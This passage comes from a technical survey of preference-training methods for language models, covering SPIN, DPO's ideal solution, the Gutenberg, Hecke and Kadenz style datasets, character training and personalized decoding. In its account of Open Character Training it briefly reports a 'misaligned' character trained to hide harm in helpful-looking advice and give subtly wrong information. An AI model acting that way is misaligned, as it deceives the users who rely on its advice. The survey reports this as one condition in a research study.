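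Two later papers argue for keeping difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses them for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training, and reports better results on UltraFeedback than with a likelihood term. A negative anchor would then provide no contrast on those pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests testing small changes to the model's parameters and favouring those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. This checks the two probabilities separately, unlike a margin-based loss.

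### Agreement among several models

Over-optimisation is a broader problem in which the training loss keeps improving while the model's answers get worse. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses it when the model generates text. The method splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the same starting model on each part, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. For each response, the combined system takes the lowest probability given by any of the resulting models, after correcting for each model's scale, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

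Taking the lower of two models' probabilities for each response mostly removes a response that only one model has come to favour by accident. Suppose one model gives the specific note to Ruth a probability of 0.3 and a nonsensical note 0.01, while the other gives them 0.2 and 0.4. The lower values are 0.2 for the specific note and 0.01 for the nonsensical one, so if these were the only two notes and no correction applied, the specific note would end up with about 95% of the probability.

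They prove that this works well when the data cover the responses a good policy would give, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO needs data covering every possible response. Their proof also doesn't require knowing the probability with which the dataset's responses were generated, which developers rarely know when the text comes from people or commercial models. In their tests, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while the combined models' win rate levelled off. At its best epoch, their method won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama, against 69.7% for DPO with a likelihood term.

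Generation is slower because several models must run together, and there is no single finished model to train further. Using too many models also lowered quality, since each one learned from less data.

The proof treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, so it leaves out the shared hidden states that cause displacement in Razin and colleagues' analysis. All the models also start from the same weights. If training them to prefer "No" over "Never" raises the probability of "Yes" in every model, taking the lowest probability across the models won't remove the increase.

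## Human-written text as chosen, the model's own text as rejected

Building a preference pair usually requires someone to decide which of two responses is better. A developer can skip that decision by always choosing the response a person wrote and rejecting the one the model wrote. He and Glass did this in 2019, but only once the model was giving a reply too often. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SPIN that instead rejects every answer the model gives and collects new ones as the model changes.

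### How SPIN works

SPIN starts with a model that has already gone through SFT and a set of prompts with human answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes an answer to every prompt.
2. The program pairs each of these answers, as the rejected response, with the human answer to the same prompt, as the chosen one.
3. Training lowers the DPO loss on the pairs, with a frozen copy of the current model as the reference.
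4. The newly trained model takes over as both the reference and the source of rejected answers, and the next round begins.

Suppose the model gives the same answers as the people in the data, with the same probabilities. A pair with answer $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected is then as common as the reverse. The first pair raises the probability of $a$ and lowers that of $b$, the second does the opposite, and on average the two effects cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that no other policy has a lower loss at this point, so training should not move the model any further.

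They tested SPIN on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts. The "human" answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its makers generated with OpenAI's models. The experiment trained a small model to write like a larger one, so it is weak evidence about human prose. In one example, the original Zephyr answered a question about commuters in Southampton with precise percentages that it had probably made up. The chosen answer began with a stock assistant phrase disclaiming access to current data, and after one round Zephyr had picked up the phrase from the chosen answers. Asked about the economy of Horsham, the model from the third round disclaimed access to recent data and then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year.

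Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2. Ordinary DPO on 62,000 pairs graded by GPT-4 reached 61.3, while another epoch of SFT on UltraChat lowered the average to 57.2. The largest gains were in school mathematics (26.8 to 39.0) and in avoiding popular falsehoods (43.7 to 54.9), while general knowledge fell by about a point. Training for more epochs within the first round did not match the second round's score, so fresh negatives helped. The model is now several generations old, and none of the benchmarks measures variety or style.

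### Where the loss leads if training never stops early

SPIN's stopping point is a special case of a more general result about pairs whose two sides come from different writers. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a person gives answer $y$ to some prompt, and $q(y)$ the probability that the source of negatives gives it. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occurs with frequency $p(a)\,q(b)$, and the reverse pair with frequency $p(b)\,q(a)$. Writing $s = \beta[\Delta(a) - \Delta(b)]$, these pairs contribute the following to the DPO loss:

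$$-\,p(a)\,q(b)\,\log\sigma(s) \;-\; p(b)\,q(a)\,\log\sigma(-s)$$

This sum is smallest when $\sigma(s)$ equals the share of these pairs in which $a$ is the chosen answer, which happens at

$$s = \log\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(b)\,q(a)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

One policy satisfies this for every pair of answers at once:

$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

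Chen and colleagues prove the formula for SPIN, where the reference model also generates the negatives, but the argument works for any negatives. If the reference model generates the negatives and $\beta = 1$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $q$ cancel and the ideal policy is exactly $p$, the human distribution.

Suppose a person opens 60% of notes to a neighbour with "Ruth," and 40% with "Dear Ruth,". The model uses "Ruth," 40% of the time and "Dear Ruth," 60%, and it serves as both the reference model and the source of the rejected notes. In 36% of the pairs, the person wrote "Ruth," and the model wrote "Dear Ruth,". In 16% it is the other way round, and in the rest the openings match. The ratio of 36 to 16 is 2.25, so training multiplies the model's odds of writing "Ruth," by $2.25^{1/\beta}$.

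| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of notes opening "Ruth," |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 44% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5.06 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 3,325 | 99.95% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, a mild preference becomes a near-absolute one. The person used "Dear Ruth," in two notes out of five, but the model now almost never uses it. This is one way to produce the kind of caricature described earlier.

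The loss keeps falling after the model passes 60%, because at that point, with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's implied preference for "Ruth," over "Dear Ruth," is only 52%, compared with 69% in the data. To notice the overshoot, a developer would have to count the openings in freshly generated notes.

### Negatives that move and negatives that stay

Regenerating the negatives makes a difference from the second round on. The next table continues the example with $\beta = 1$ and a new reference each round. In one version the current model writes the negatives, as in SPIN, and in the other the original model always writes them.

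| Round | "Ruth," with new negatives | "Ruth," with original negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 60% | 88% |

With new negatives, the push disappears once the model's own notes match the target. The original negatives still reflect a preference for "Dear Ruth,", so every round pushes the model away from a habit it no longer has. Keeping the original reference as well would prevent this drift at $\beta = 1$, since each round would then have the same solution, but at $\beta = 0.1$ that solution is the 99.95% in the earlier table.

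New negatives don't guarantee stability either. According to the formula, each complete round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the person's by $1 - 1/\beta$, so the gap shrinks only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ it grows ninefold and changes sign, so the model would go from opening nearly every note with "Ruth," to practically never doing so. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in their first three rounds and 5 in the last. They read the formula as confirming that SPIN converges on the human distribution, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it doesn't converge if each round runs to completion.

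Chen and colleagues' model still improved steadily, so its rounds presumably ended long before it reached the ideal solution. The formula assumes unlimited data, a model that can set the probability of every answer independently, and training that continues until the loss can fall no further. Real models share parameters between answers, as the previous two sections described, and Chen and colleagues trained for only two epochs per round at a very low learning rate. In the example, the odds need to rise 2.25-fold to match the person and 3,325-fold to reach the ideal solution at $\beta = 0.1$, so a short run can easily end closer to matching the person. How far the odds move then depends largely on the length of training, whereas in the formula it depends on $\beta$.

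Limited data doesn't help in the same way. With one human answer and one model answer per prompt, the model never sees the reverse pair for that prompt, and the loss on a single pair keeps falling however much more likely the human answer becomes relative to the model's. The model can learn that people sometimes write "Dear Ruth," only by generalising from other prompts.

### Repairs to SPIN

Researchers who reran SPIN found it less steady than the original results suggested. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that the released code takes its negatives from the last two checkpoints, although the published algorithm uses only the latest. They compared the two approaches on Gemma-2B, using a variant of SPIN that adds a KL penalty towards the original model. Over three rounds, the benchmark average rose from 46.63 to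 46.69 with one checkpoint and from 46.65 to 47.60 with two. The difference is less than a point, and over half of it comes from school mathematics.

In the ideal case, mixing in older negatives would slightly hurt the model. With $\beta = 1$, the model in the example would reach 60% in the first round, overshoot to 69% in the second and fall back to 65% in the third, because half of the negatives come from an earlier version of the model. The benefit in practice must come from something the formula leaves out, perhaps a smaller change in the data from one round to the next.

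Alami and colleagues also tried negatives from all earlier checkpoints, which slightly raised conversation-test scores for writing and science questions but lowered them for reasoning. The added KL penalty helped on some tasks, but giving the original model more than a fifth of the total weight kept the policy so close to it that scores hardly improved, so they settled on a twentieth.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran SPIN for five rounds on Zephyr and saw the average over ten benchmarks peak in the third. Their alternative adds a third answer, $y_0$, which the initial model writes once before training, and removes the reference model. After the first round, the loss for each prompt is

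$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - 0.1\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term of the loss ranks the human answer above the latest model's answer, and the second ranks the latest model's answer above the initial model's. The initial model's answers are therefore fixed negative examples, used alongside the latest model's answers, which change during training. Wang and colleagues also tested the loss without its second term, which isolates the effect of the fixed negatives.

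| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Pairs without a reference model | 39.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Triplets without a reference model | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

The initial model scored 38.6. The anchor adds about 1.7 points by the fifth round, and almost half of that gain comes from one instruction-following test.

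Wang and colleagues argue that SPIN declines because, once the model's answer is identical to the human one, the loss is the same for every policy and the model can drift. This is true for a pair of identical answers. But when the two sides only have the same distribution, most pairs still contain different answers, and Chen and colleagues' proof shows that leaving the model unchanged is then optimal. A simpler explanation is noise, since the opposing updates cancel only on average and each prompt supplies very few pairs.

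The triplet loss also lacks SPIN's stopping point. Without a reference, the ideal solution of the first term at this setting is proportional to $p/q$ alone. If a model already matched the human data, $p$ would equal $q$, and the loss would favour equal probability for every answer. The scores improved anyway, which again suggests that these runs end far from their ideal solutions.

Wang and colleagues removed the reference model because SPIN rewards an increase in an answer's probability, even if that probability remains low. In nearly half of the training pairs they examined, the human answer had the higher reward but was still less likely than the model's. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. People's answers vary so much that even a model that reproduced human writing exactly would give many individual human answers a low probability.

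### When the rejected answer is correct

SPIN rejects the model's answers because the model wrote them, even when they are good. It is hard to measure how often this happens in prose, but spreadsheet formulas can be run to check their results. Xie (2026), in *Formula SPIN*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn questions about a table into formulas and found that 15% to 20% of the model's formulas in each round gave the reference result in a different form. The model might write A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 where the reference has SUM(A1:A5), and the reverse might happen in another example, so plain SPIN trained the model toward each form in some examples and away from it in others. The share of plain SPIN's formulas that exactly matched the reference peaked at 71.9% in the second round and fell to 70.6% by the fourth.

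Xie's version runs both the reference formula and the model's before training. A model formula that gives a wrong result counts fully as a negative, and one that is correct but written differently counts for at most a quarter as much. It discards exact copies of the reference and formulas that fail to run. Exact matches then rose from 68.2% after SFT to 70.1%, 72.5%, 74.1% and 74.9% over four rounds.

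The gains flattened after three or four rounds, as they had for Chen and colleagues. One reason is that the method runs out of negatives. By the fourth round, 76% of the formulas the model wrote for training were identical to the reference, so they provided no training signal. The schedule also contributed. Both studies raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 and used a lower learning rate in the fourth round, which would have made that round's gain small anyway.

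A formula can be tested by running it, but there is no equivalent test for whether prose is generic. If a person and the model both tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, in different words, SPIN still uses the model's answer as the rejected example.

### Novels against model prose

The open "Gutenberg" datasets apply the same idea to fiction, with fixed negatives. The chosen responses are passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, and the rejected responses are synthetic versions of those passages. Hobbyists use the datasets to train adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model writes.

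In 2026 the developer nbeerbower released an adapter for Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines. It was trained for one epoch of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on 3,719 pairs from the Alembic-DPO dataset. The dataset includes a judge model's vote on each pair, but nbeerbower ignored these votes. The prompts were reconstructed from the text of the novel, and a judge could prefer the machine version for following the prompt more closely.

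| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | about 50% | 100% |
| DPO loss | about 1.8 | 0.005 |
| Reward margin | near 0 | 21.0 |
| Negative log-likelihood on held-out text | 1.785 | 1.689 |

The starting loss is odd because a policy identical to its reference has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The other figures show that the model learned to separate chosen from rejected text almost perfectly within 116 updates. If the held-out text is the human prose, as seems likely, that prose also became slightly more probable, so likelihood displacement did not occur on average.

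None of these measurements was made on text the adapted model wrote. The adapter is meant for literary fiction "where generic AI phrasing is undesirable", but nbeerbower reports no count of stock phrases, no test of variety and no comparison by readers. The warnings that it may use period diction or favour longer continuations are also expectations, not results. A perfect ranking doesn't show that the adapted model writes less generic prose, because a model can tell an old novel from machine prose by many surface differences unrelated to how generic the prose is.

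Two related datasets try to control those differences by making the novelist's passage worse in one respect. Hecke-DPO, which Schneewolf Labs published on Hugging Face in July 2026, contains 1,404 pairs from 25 works. A model added hedges such as "perhaps" and "arguably" to each rejected passage, so the rejected version of *Pride and Prejudice* opens, "It is, arguably, a truth universally acknowledged". Automatic checks require at least three times as many hedges as in the original, while sentence rhythm and most of the content have to stay the same. The model's writing ability doesn't limit the quality of the pairs, because it only has to make good prose worse.

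However, the rejected passages may be unlike anything a model would write by default. In one, from Mark Twain, the word "perhaps" appears on its own after lines of dialogue, and hedges rise from 3 to 50 per thousand words. Li, Feng and colleagues found that in dialogue, negatives helped when they were replies a dull model would really give. Unlikely negatives are also the ones that cause squeezing. The makers warn that training against hedging alone can overcorrect. The formula for the ideal solution also suggests this, because a small $\beta$ would favour a model that almost never hedges, while the novelists sometimes do.

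Kadenz-DPO, also on Hugging Face, has 596 pairs about rhythm, based on measurements of model output. The standard deviation of sentence length divided by the mean was 0.74 for passages by novelists and 0.46 to 0.55 for three recent models. The rejected texts are the novelists' passages after fixed rules split long sentences and joined short ones, which lowered the figure by 0.21 on average. They resemble real model output on this one feature, which makes them better negatives than Twain passages with "perhaps" added after every line.

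But the rules also introduced faults. Some splits leave fragments, which the makers acknowledge, and some joins treat the full stop in "Mr." as the end of a sentence, producing "Mr, and bennet could not have chosen better." A model could lower its loss on such a pair by learning to avoid broken English, which it hardly ever wrote anyway. Neither dataset's page reports results from a model trained on that dataset. All the chosen passages in Kadenz-DPO come from fiction published before 1930, and its makers expect training on them to make a model's diction more old-fashioned, with a stronger effect if a developer combines the dataset with Hecke-DPO.

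## Default answers as negatives when training a character or one person's style

The fiction datasets in the previous section pool many novelists, so at best they teach a general literary style. A game needs a character whose voice stays the same across conversations, and a writing assistant may need to sound like its user. In both cases, answers in the default assistant voice are obvious negative examples. They are also easy to collect, because the model produces them whenever nobody asks for a different voice.

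### A teacher in character against the student's default

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open implementation of character training, the part of post-training in which companies shape an assistant's personality. Each character has a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The 11 characters are sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (which tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first) and misaligned (which hides harm in helpful-looking advice). The student models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B that already wrote like assistants.

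They built the preference pairs in four steps:

1. They combined a public set of general instructions with new prompts that bring out each trait.
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered each prompt with the constitution in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a user doesn't see. They also started its reasoning for it, so that it would think about how to express the traits. Its answer became the chosen response.
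3. The student answered the same prompt without any such instructions. Its answer became the rejected response.
4. They dropped the constitution and the reasoning, which left a user's prompt and two answers.

Because of the last step, the student is trained without any request to play a part, so it learns to answer ordinary questions in character by default.

The loss is DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, plus a likelihood term on the chosen answers and a per-token KL penalty. The likelihood term has a weight of 0.1, but its strength also depends on whether it is divided by length. The KL penalty partly counteracts the effect of the negatives, as described earlier.

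The second and final stage is supervised fine-tuning, which uses no negatives. For training data, the student, now in character, writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a biography or a letter to its earlier self, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself.

### How the students changed

Models describe their own personalities unreliably, so Maiya and colleagues measured the students' choices instead. They offered a student two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model inferred the choice from the student's answer. They used 25,000 such choices to calculate an Elo score for each trait, as in chess ratings.

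Before training, the three students had different defaults. Qwen was more formal and methodical, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable. After training on the loving constitution, the average correlation between their rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Their rankings converged, as one would expect if the direction of change comes from the chosen answers.

Traits opposed to the constitution lost points, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the students learned the intent of the text as well as its literal content. Some losses were inevitable because one trait gains Elo points at another's expense, so the particular traits that fell are better evidence. The loving and flourishing students became less arrogant, and the misaligned ones became less remorseful.

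The researchers tested whether the models would stay in character when given added instructions, such as a demand to stop role-playing. They trained a classifier to recognise which of the 11 characters an answer came from. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to the assistant's voice. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal state, worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The fine-tuned students did best on average.

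In another test, the original model answered a question in its default voice, and the trained student then responded to "Tell me more". The first two rows below give the classifier's F1 score for that second answer, where 1 means it recognised every character correctly. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained student more coherent than an alternative.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
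|---|---|---|---|
| In character after the DPO stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than the DPO stage alone | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The classifier must name one of the 11 characters, and it can probably recognise an exaggerated performance more easily than a subtle one, so a caricature could score well. GLM 4.5 Air judged coherence and also wrote the chosen answers, so it may give higher scores to students that write as it does. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based evaluation may be circular here and suggest adding human raters.

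They also report that training hardly affected general ability, except with the misaligned character, whose constitution asks for subtly wrong information. Most of the scores support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving character and to 47.9 with the flourishing one. Its score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 59.5 to about 70 with both. The standard errors are under 1.5 points, so these changes are unlikely to be noise.

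Parts of the default survived training in some sample answers. When asked to invite five historical figures to dinner, the original Llama chose Leonardo da Vinci, Frida Kahlo, Albert Einstein, Virginia Woolf and Nelson Mandela. After DPO with the remorseful character, it apologised for its poor knowledge of history, then invited Leonardo, Kahlo and Einstein again, along with Marie Curie and Shakespeare. The fully trained version apologised even more and still invited those three. The original model's haiku were nearly all about winter, twilight or moonlight. After DPO with the humorous character, the sample haiku was still about snowflakes, and only the second stage produced one about popcorn.

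These are single samples. The result is fine for Maiya and colleagues' purpose, since they set out to change the manner of the answers more than their content. But a novelist who is tired of seeing the same few names would gain little from an assistant that suggests those names in an apologetic tone.

### Whether the rejected answers helped

These experiments compare the DPO stage alone with both stages together, or training with prompting and steering, but none of them varies the rejected answers. Supervised fine-tuning on only the teacher's answers would show how much the negatives add, but Maiya and colleagues don't report such a run.

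The two sides of each pair also differ in ways unrelated to character. GLM 4.5 Air is a different model that reasoned before it answered, and it presumably has its own favourite phrases, formatting and typical length. Let $p_c$ be the teacher's distribution in character, $p_n$ the same teacher's distribution without a constitution, and $q$ the student's default. The ideal DPO solution from the previous section depends on the ratio of $p_c$ to $q$, which splits into two parts:

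$$\log\frac{p_c(y)}{q(y)} = \log\frac{p_c(y)}{p_n(y)} + \log\frac{p_n(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first part is the constitution's effect on the teacher. The second is the difference between GLM and the student, which would exist even without a constitution. DPO amplifies both by $1/\beta$.

Suppose GLM puts a bulleted list in 30% of its answers, whether or not it is playing a character, and the student does so in 60%. The pairs would then train the student to avoid lists, even though lists have nothing to do with the character. If training at $\beta = 0.1$ reached its ideal solution, the student would practically never write a list. If the rejected answers came from the uninstructed teacher instead, $q$ would equal $p_n$ and the second part would disappear. But those answers would be off-policy, and many of them might be unlikely under the student, which risks the squeezing effect.

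The 11 characters provide a partial control. They share one teacher and one method of producing negatives, so GLM's habits can't explain how a classifier tells the sarcastic student from the loving one. The students learned their characters, but they might have learned them just as well from the chosen answers alone.

### Removing the character from the prompt

A developer can avoid some of the mismatch between writers by taking a model that already plays the character and deleting part of the description from its prompt. Zhu (2026) did this in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model trained to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters. The prompt describes the character's typical words, punctuation, sentence structure and attitude. The model writes a plan, then the rewrite.

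After supervised fine-tuning, Zhu removed the list of typical words from the prompt and ran the model again. The new rewrites kept the sentence's meaning but sounded bland, and Zhu used them as the rejected responses. Zhu also discarded pairs with very different lengths so that the model couldn't learn to prefer one length over another.

The plans caused a problem. If a response consists of a plan $r$ and a rewrite $o$, its log-probability has two parts:

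$$\log \pi(r, o \mid x) = \log \pi(r \mid x) + \log \pi(o \mid x, r)$$

A plan made without the word list looks different from one made with it, so the model can widen the margin by changing how it plans without changing how it writes. Zhu fixed this by copying the chosen plan into the rejected response. The identical plans cancel out, and only the rewrites affect the margin. The rejected response then shows a model planning to use the character's words and not using them, a fault Zhu had noticed after supervised fine-tuning.

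In the results below, "meaning" is similarity to the neutral sentence and "style" is similarity to the character's own lines. "Valid style" is the style score if the meaning score is above 0.75, and zero otherwise.

| Training | Meaning | Style | Valid style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.610 |
| Followed by DPO with separate plans | 0.860 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| Followed by DPO with a shared plan | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.632 |

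DPO raised the style score by the same amount with shared and separate plans, which weakens Zhu's conclusion that sharing the plan directs training towards carrying out the style. Sharing improved the meaning score instead, so the shortcut seems to have harmed the content more than the style. The gain in valid style is also small for a test of 150 sentences, and Zhu's significance tests compare the final model with other systems, not with the version before DPO. One of the eight characters did better with separate plans.

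The chosen rewrites' implicit reward, $\beta\Delta(y_w)$, also fell during training, which is a sign of likelihood displacement. Zhu suspects this happened because the two rewrites in each pair are very similar. Deleting one cue from a prompt will often produce similar pairs too, since everything else about the task stays the same.

A high style score can go with low fidelity. In Zhu's comparison, GLM-4.7, a much larger model that received only a prompt, scored 0.958 on style but only 0.614 on meaning. In one example, the original was a neutral sentence about having no special plans for the weekend and continuing to train. Rewriting it in the voice of Zhongli, a dignified video game character, GLM-4.7 added alchemy and a contract with his homeland. Zhu's model kept to the original and made the phrasing a little more restrained. A judge model still gave GLM-4.7 an average of 4.92 out of 5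 for staying in character, against 3.14 for Zhu's model.

The prompts in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* normally describe the user and the character, then give the conversation so far. To get rejected replies, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) replaced both descriptions with statements that the user and the character were unknown. The resulting replies fit the conversation but no particular user or character, so they are close to pure examples of generic responses. The chosen replies came from the dataset, and DPO started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on them.

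Each model's score measures how much information its replies carry about the prompt, including the user and the character, compared with the replies in the dataset. A score of zero means the model's replies depend on the prompt as much as the dataset's do, and a negative score means they depend on it less. The figures are averages over 12 test sets, 11 of which contain unfamiliar kinds of user, character or conversation.

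| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with five examples in the prompt | −0.265 | −0.435 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | −0.057 | −0.093 |
| SFT, then DPO against "unknown" replies | −0.253 | −0.489 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best of five samples | −0.722 | −0.233 |
| SFT, then GRPO | −0.041 | −0.087 |

This is a bad result for DPO with bland negatives. The rejected replies lacked the quality that the score measures, yet training against them made the models worse at it. Scores also fell on the test set that resembled the training data, from −0.067 to −0.287 for Qwen, so unfamiliar characters don't explain the drop.

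The cause is unclear. It may be likelihood displacement, since both replies continue the same conversation and may be quite similar. But fine-tuning on the best of five samples uses no negatives and did even worse on Qwen, so other kinds of further training can also lower this score. GRPO does use negatives, and it did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning. Its negatives are on-policy and are judged on how well each one fits the user and the character, whereas the "unknown" replies are treated as bad even if they suit the character.

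### Another character's reply, or the wrong name

Takayama and colleagues (2025) replace the persona with a different one instead of deleting it, so the rejected reply has a distinct voice, but the wrong one.

The formula for the ideal solution helps to show how this differs from deletion. Suppose one model plays every character, and the replacement is drawn at random. Across many pairs, the rejected replies then follow the average over all characters, $p(y \mid x)$, while the chosen ones follow $p(y \mid x, c)$ for the character $c$. Training therefore favours replies with a high value of

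$$\log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

This is the mutual information score from the dialogue systems of 2015, with the character in place of the message. A reply scores high if this character would give it and most other characters wouldn't.

Take the ship's cook from the earlier example, with invented figures for how often two features appear in replies.

| Feature | The cook | No persona | Other characters |
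|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the sea | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Contains a bulleted list | 1% | 40% | 1% |

Deleting the persona produces negatives that differ from the cook's replies most in their use of lists. The odds of a list are about 66 times higher in the default replies than in the cook's, while the odds of mentioning the sea are about 25 times higher in the cook's. Swapping in another persona leaves only the mentions of the sea as a difference, because no character uses lists much. Deletion therefore mostly trains the model to stop sounding like an assistant, which every character requires, while a swap trains it to sound like this cook rather than the ship's doctor. A swap would suit a model that can already play characters but makes them too alike. Either method could make the cook mention the sea too often, because of the overshoot derived in the previous section.

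Negatives can also target a single fact about the assistant. Dicta-LM 3.0, a family of models for Hebrew, was trained with negatives in which the model misstates who or what it is. A model that has trained on another assistant's output may well give that assistant's name as its own. Such an answer is false, so nobody has to judge whether it is too bland. But if the chosen and rejected answers differ only in a name, they resemble the pairs of "No" and "Never" described earlier, and some of the probability could go to a third name that is also wrong.

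A pair can also teach the wrong identity by accident. In Open Character Training, the teacher's system prompt called it ChatGLM. If a training prompt asked for the assistant's name, the chosen answer could be wrong for the student even when the rejected answer was right. The second stage used the student's own name, which may have corrected any such errors.

### One user's writing

For a real person, the chosen side already exists in the form of past reviews, headlines or abstracts. What is missing is a set of texts that the person would not have written. Other people's texts could serve, but they raise privacy problems. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, therefore generate the negatives in a method called CoPe:

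1. Supervised fine-tuning on other users' texts produces a model that knows the task, such as writing headlines.
2. Further fine-tuning on one user's texts produces an adapter for that user. These two steps make up an earlier method, OPPU, which serves as the baseline.
3. For each of the user's past prompts, the task model writes three candidates. The program compares each candidate's probability under the user's model and the task model, and keeps the one with the lowest ratio.
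4. DPO then trains the user's model, with the user's real text as the chosen response and that candidate as the rejected one.

The table shows step 3 with invented log-probabilities.

| Candidate | User's model | Task model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −18 | −2 |
| 2 | −25 | −24 | −1 |
| 3 | −30 | −22 | −8 |

Candidate 3 becomes the negative because it is fairly likely under the task model but not under the user's model. The task model already produces headlines, so the pair differs less in format than it would with an untrained model's answer. However, the rule tends to pick responses that are already unlikely under the model about to be trained, and these cause squeezing.

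CoPe also contrasts the two models while it generates text. At each step it picks the token with the highest value of $\log \pi_{\text{user}} - \alpha \log \pi_{\text{task}}$, where $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.3. It considers only tokens that the user model rates at least a tenth as likely as its most likely token, which should prevent the gibberish that the early dialogue systems produced.

Bu and colleagues measured the results with ROUGE-L, using what the user actually wrote as the comparison text. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

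| Method | Abstracts | Headlines |
|---|---|---|
| User's adapter only (OPPU) | 0.218 | 0.181 |
| With DPO | 0.230 | 0.182 |
| With contrast during generation | 0.232 | 0.183 |
| With both | 0.239 | 0.184 |

DPO helped a little on abstracts and hardly at all on headlines. The contrast during generation, which requires no training on negatives, did slightly better. These runs don't show whether the least user-like candidate makes a better negative than a random one.

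### When the user's text is chosen and the scores fall

In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from similar pairs. They used LLaMA2-7B and the 50 most active users in each of four datasets. In their plain DPO baseline, the chosen response is always the user's real text and the rejected response is a random sample from the base model. They also tested CoPe's sampling rule without training a separate adapter for each user.

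Their own method, GAP-DPO, takes both halves of the pair from the model. It draws ten samples for each prompt and scores each one by its overlap with the user's real text. Let $u^+$ and $u^-$ be the scores of two samples and $m$ the DPO margin between them under an earlier or auxiliary model. The method selects the pair with the largest value of

$$\sigma(-\beta m)\,(u^{+} - u^{-})$$

Jin and colleagues derive this as an estimate of how much one DPO update on the pair would raise the expected overlap. The first factor is larger for pairs that the model doesn't yet rank correctly, and the second is larger when the responses differ more in quality. The estimate assumes that an update on one response hardly affects the other. The work on likelihood displacement makes this doubtful for similar responses, although a more general proof allows some interaction. DICE, another baseline, also takes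 both responses in each pair from the model, but selects them by implicit reward, without using the user's text.

All columns except the last give ROUGE-L.

| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Books | Books (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one adapter for all users | 0.190 | 0.275 | 0.205 | 0.138 | 0.228 |
| SFT, one adapter per user (OPPU) | 0.196 | 0.292 | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.254 |
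| DPO, user's text over a model sample | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.314 |
| DPO with CoPe's sampling rule | 0.107 | 0.226 | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.311 |
| DICE | 0.245 | 0.292 | 0.181 | 0.146 | 0.242 |
| GAP-DPO | 0.255 | 0.312 | 0.239 | 0.176 | 0.299 |

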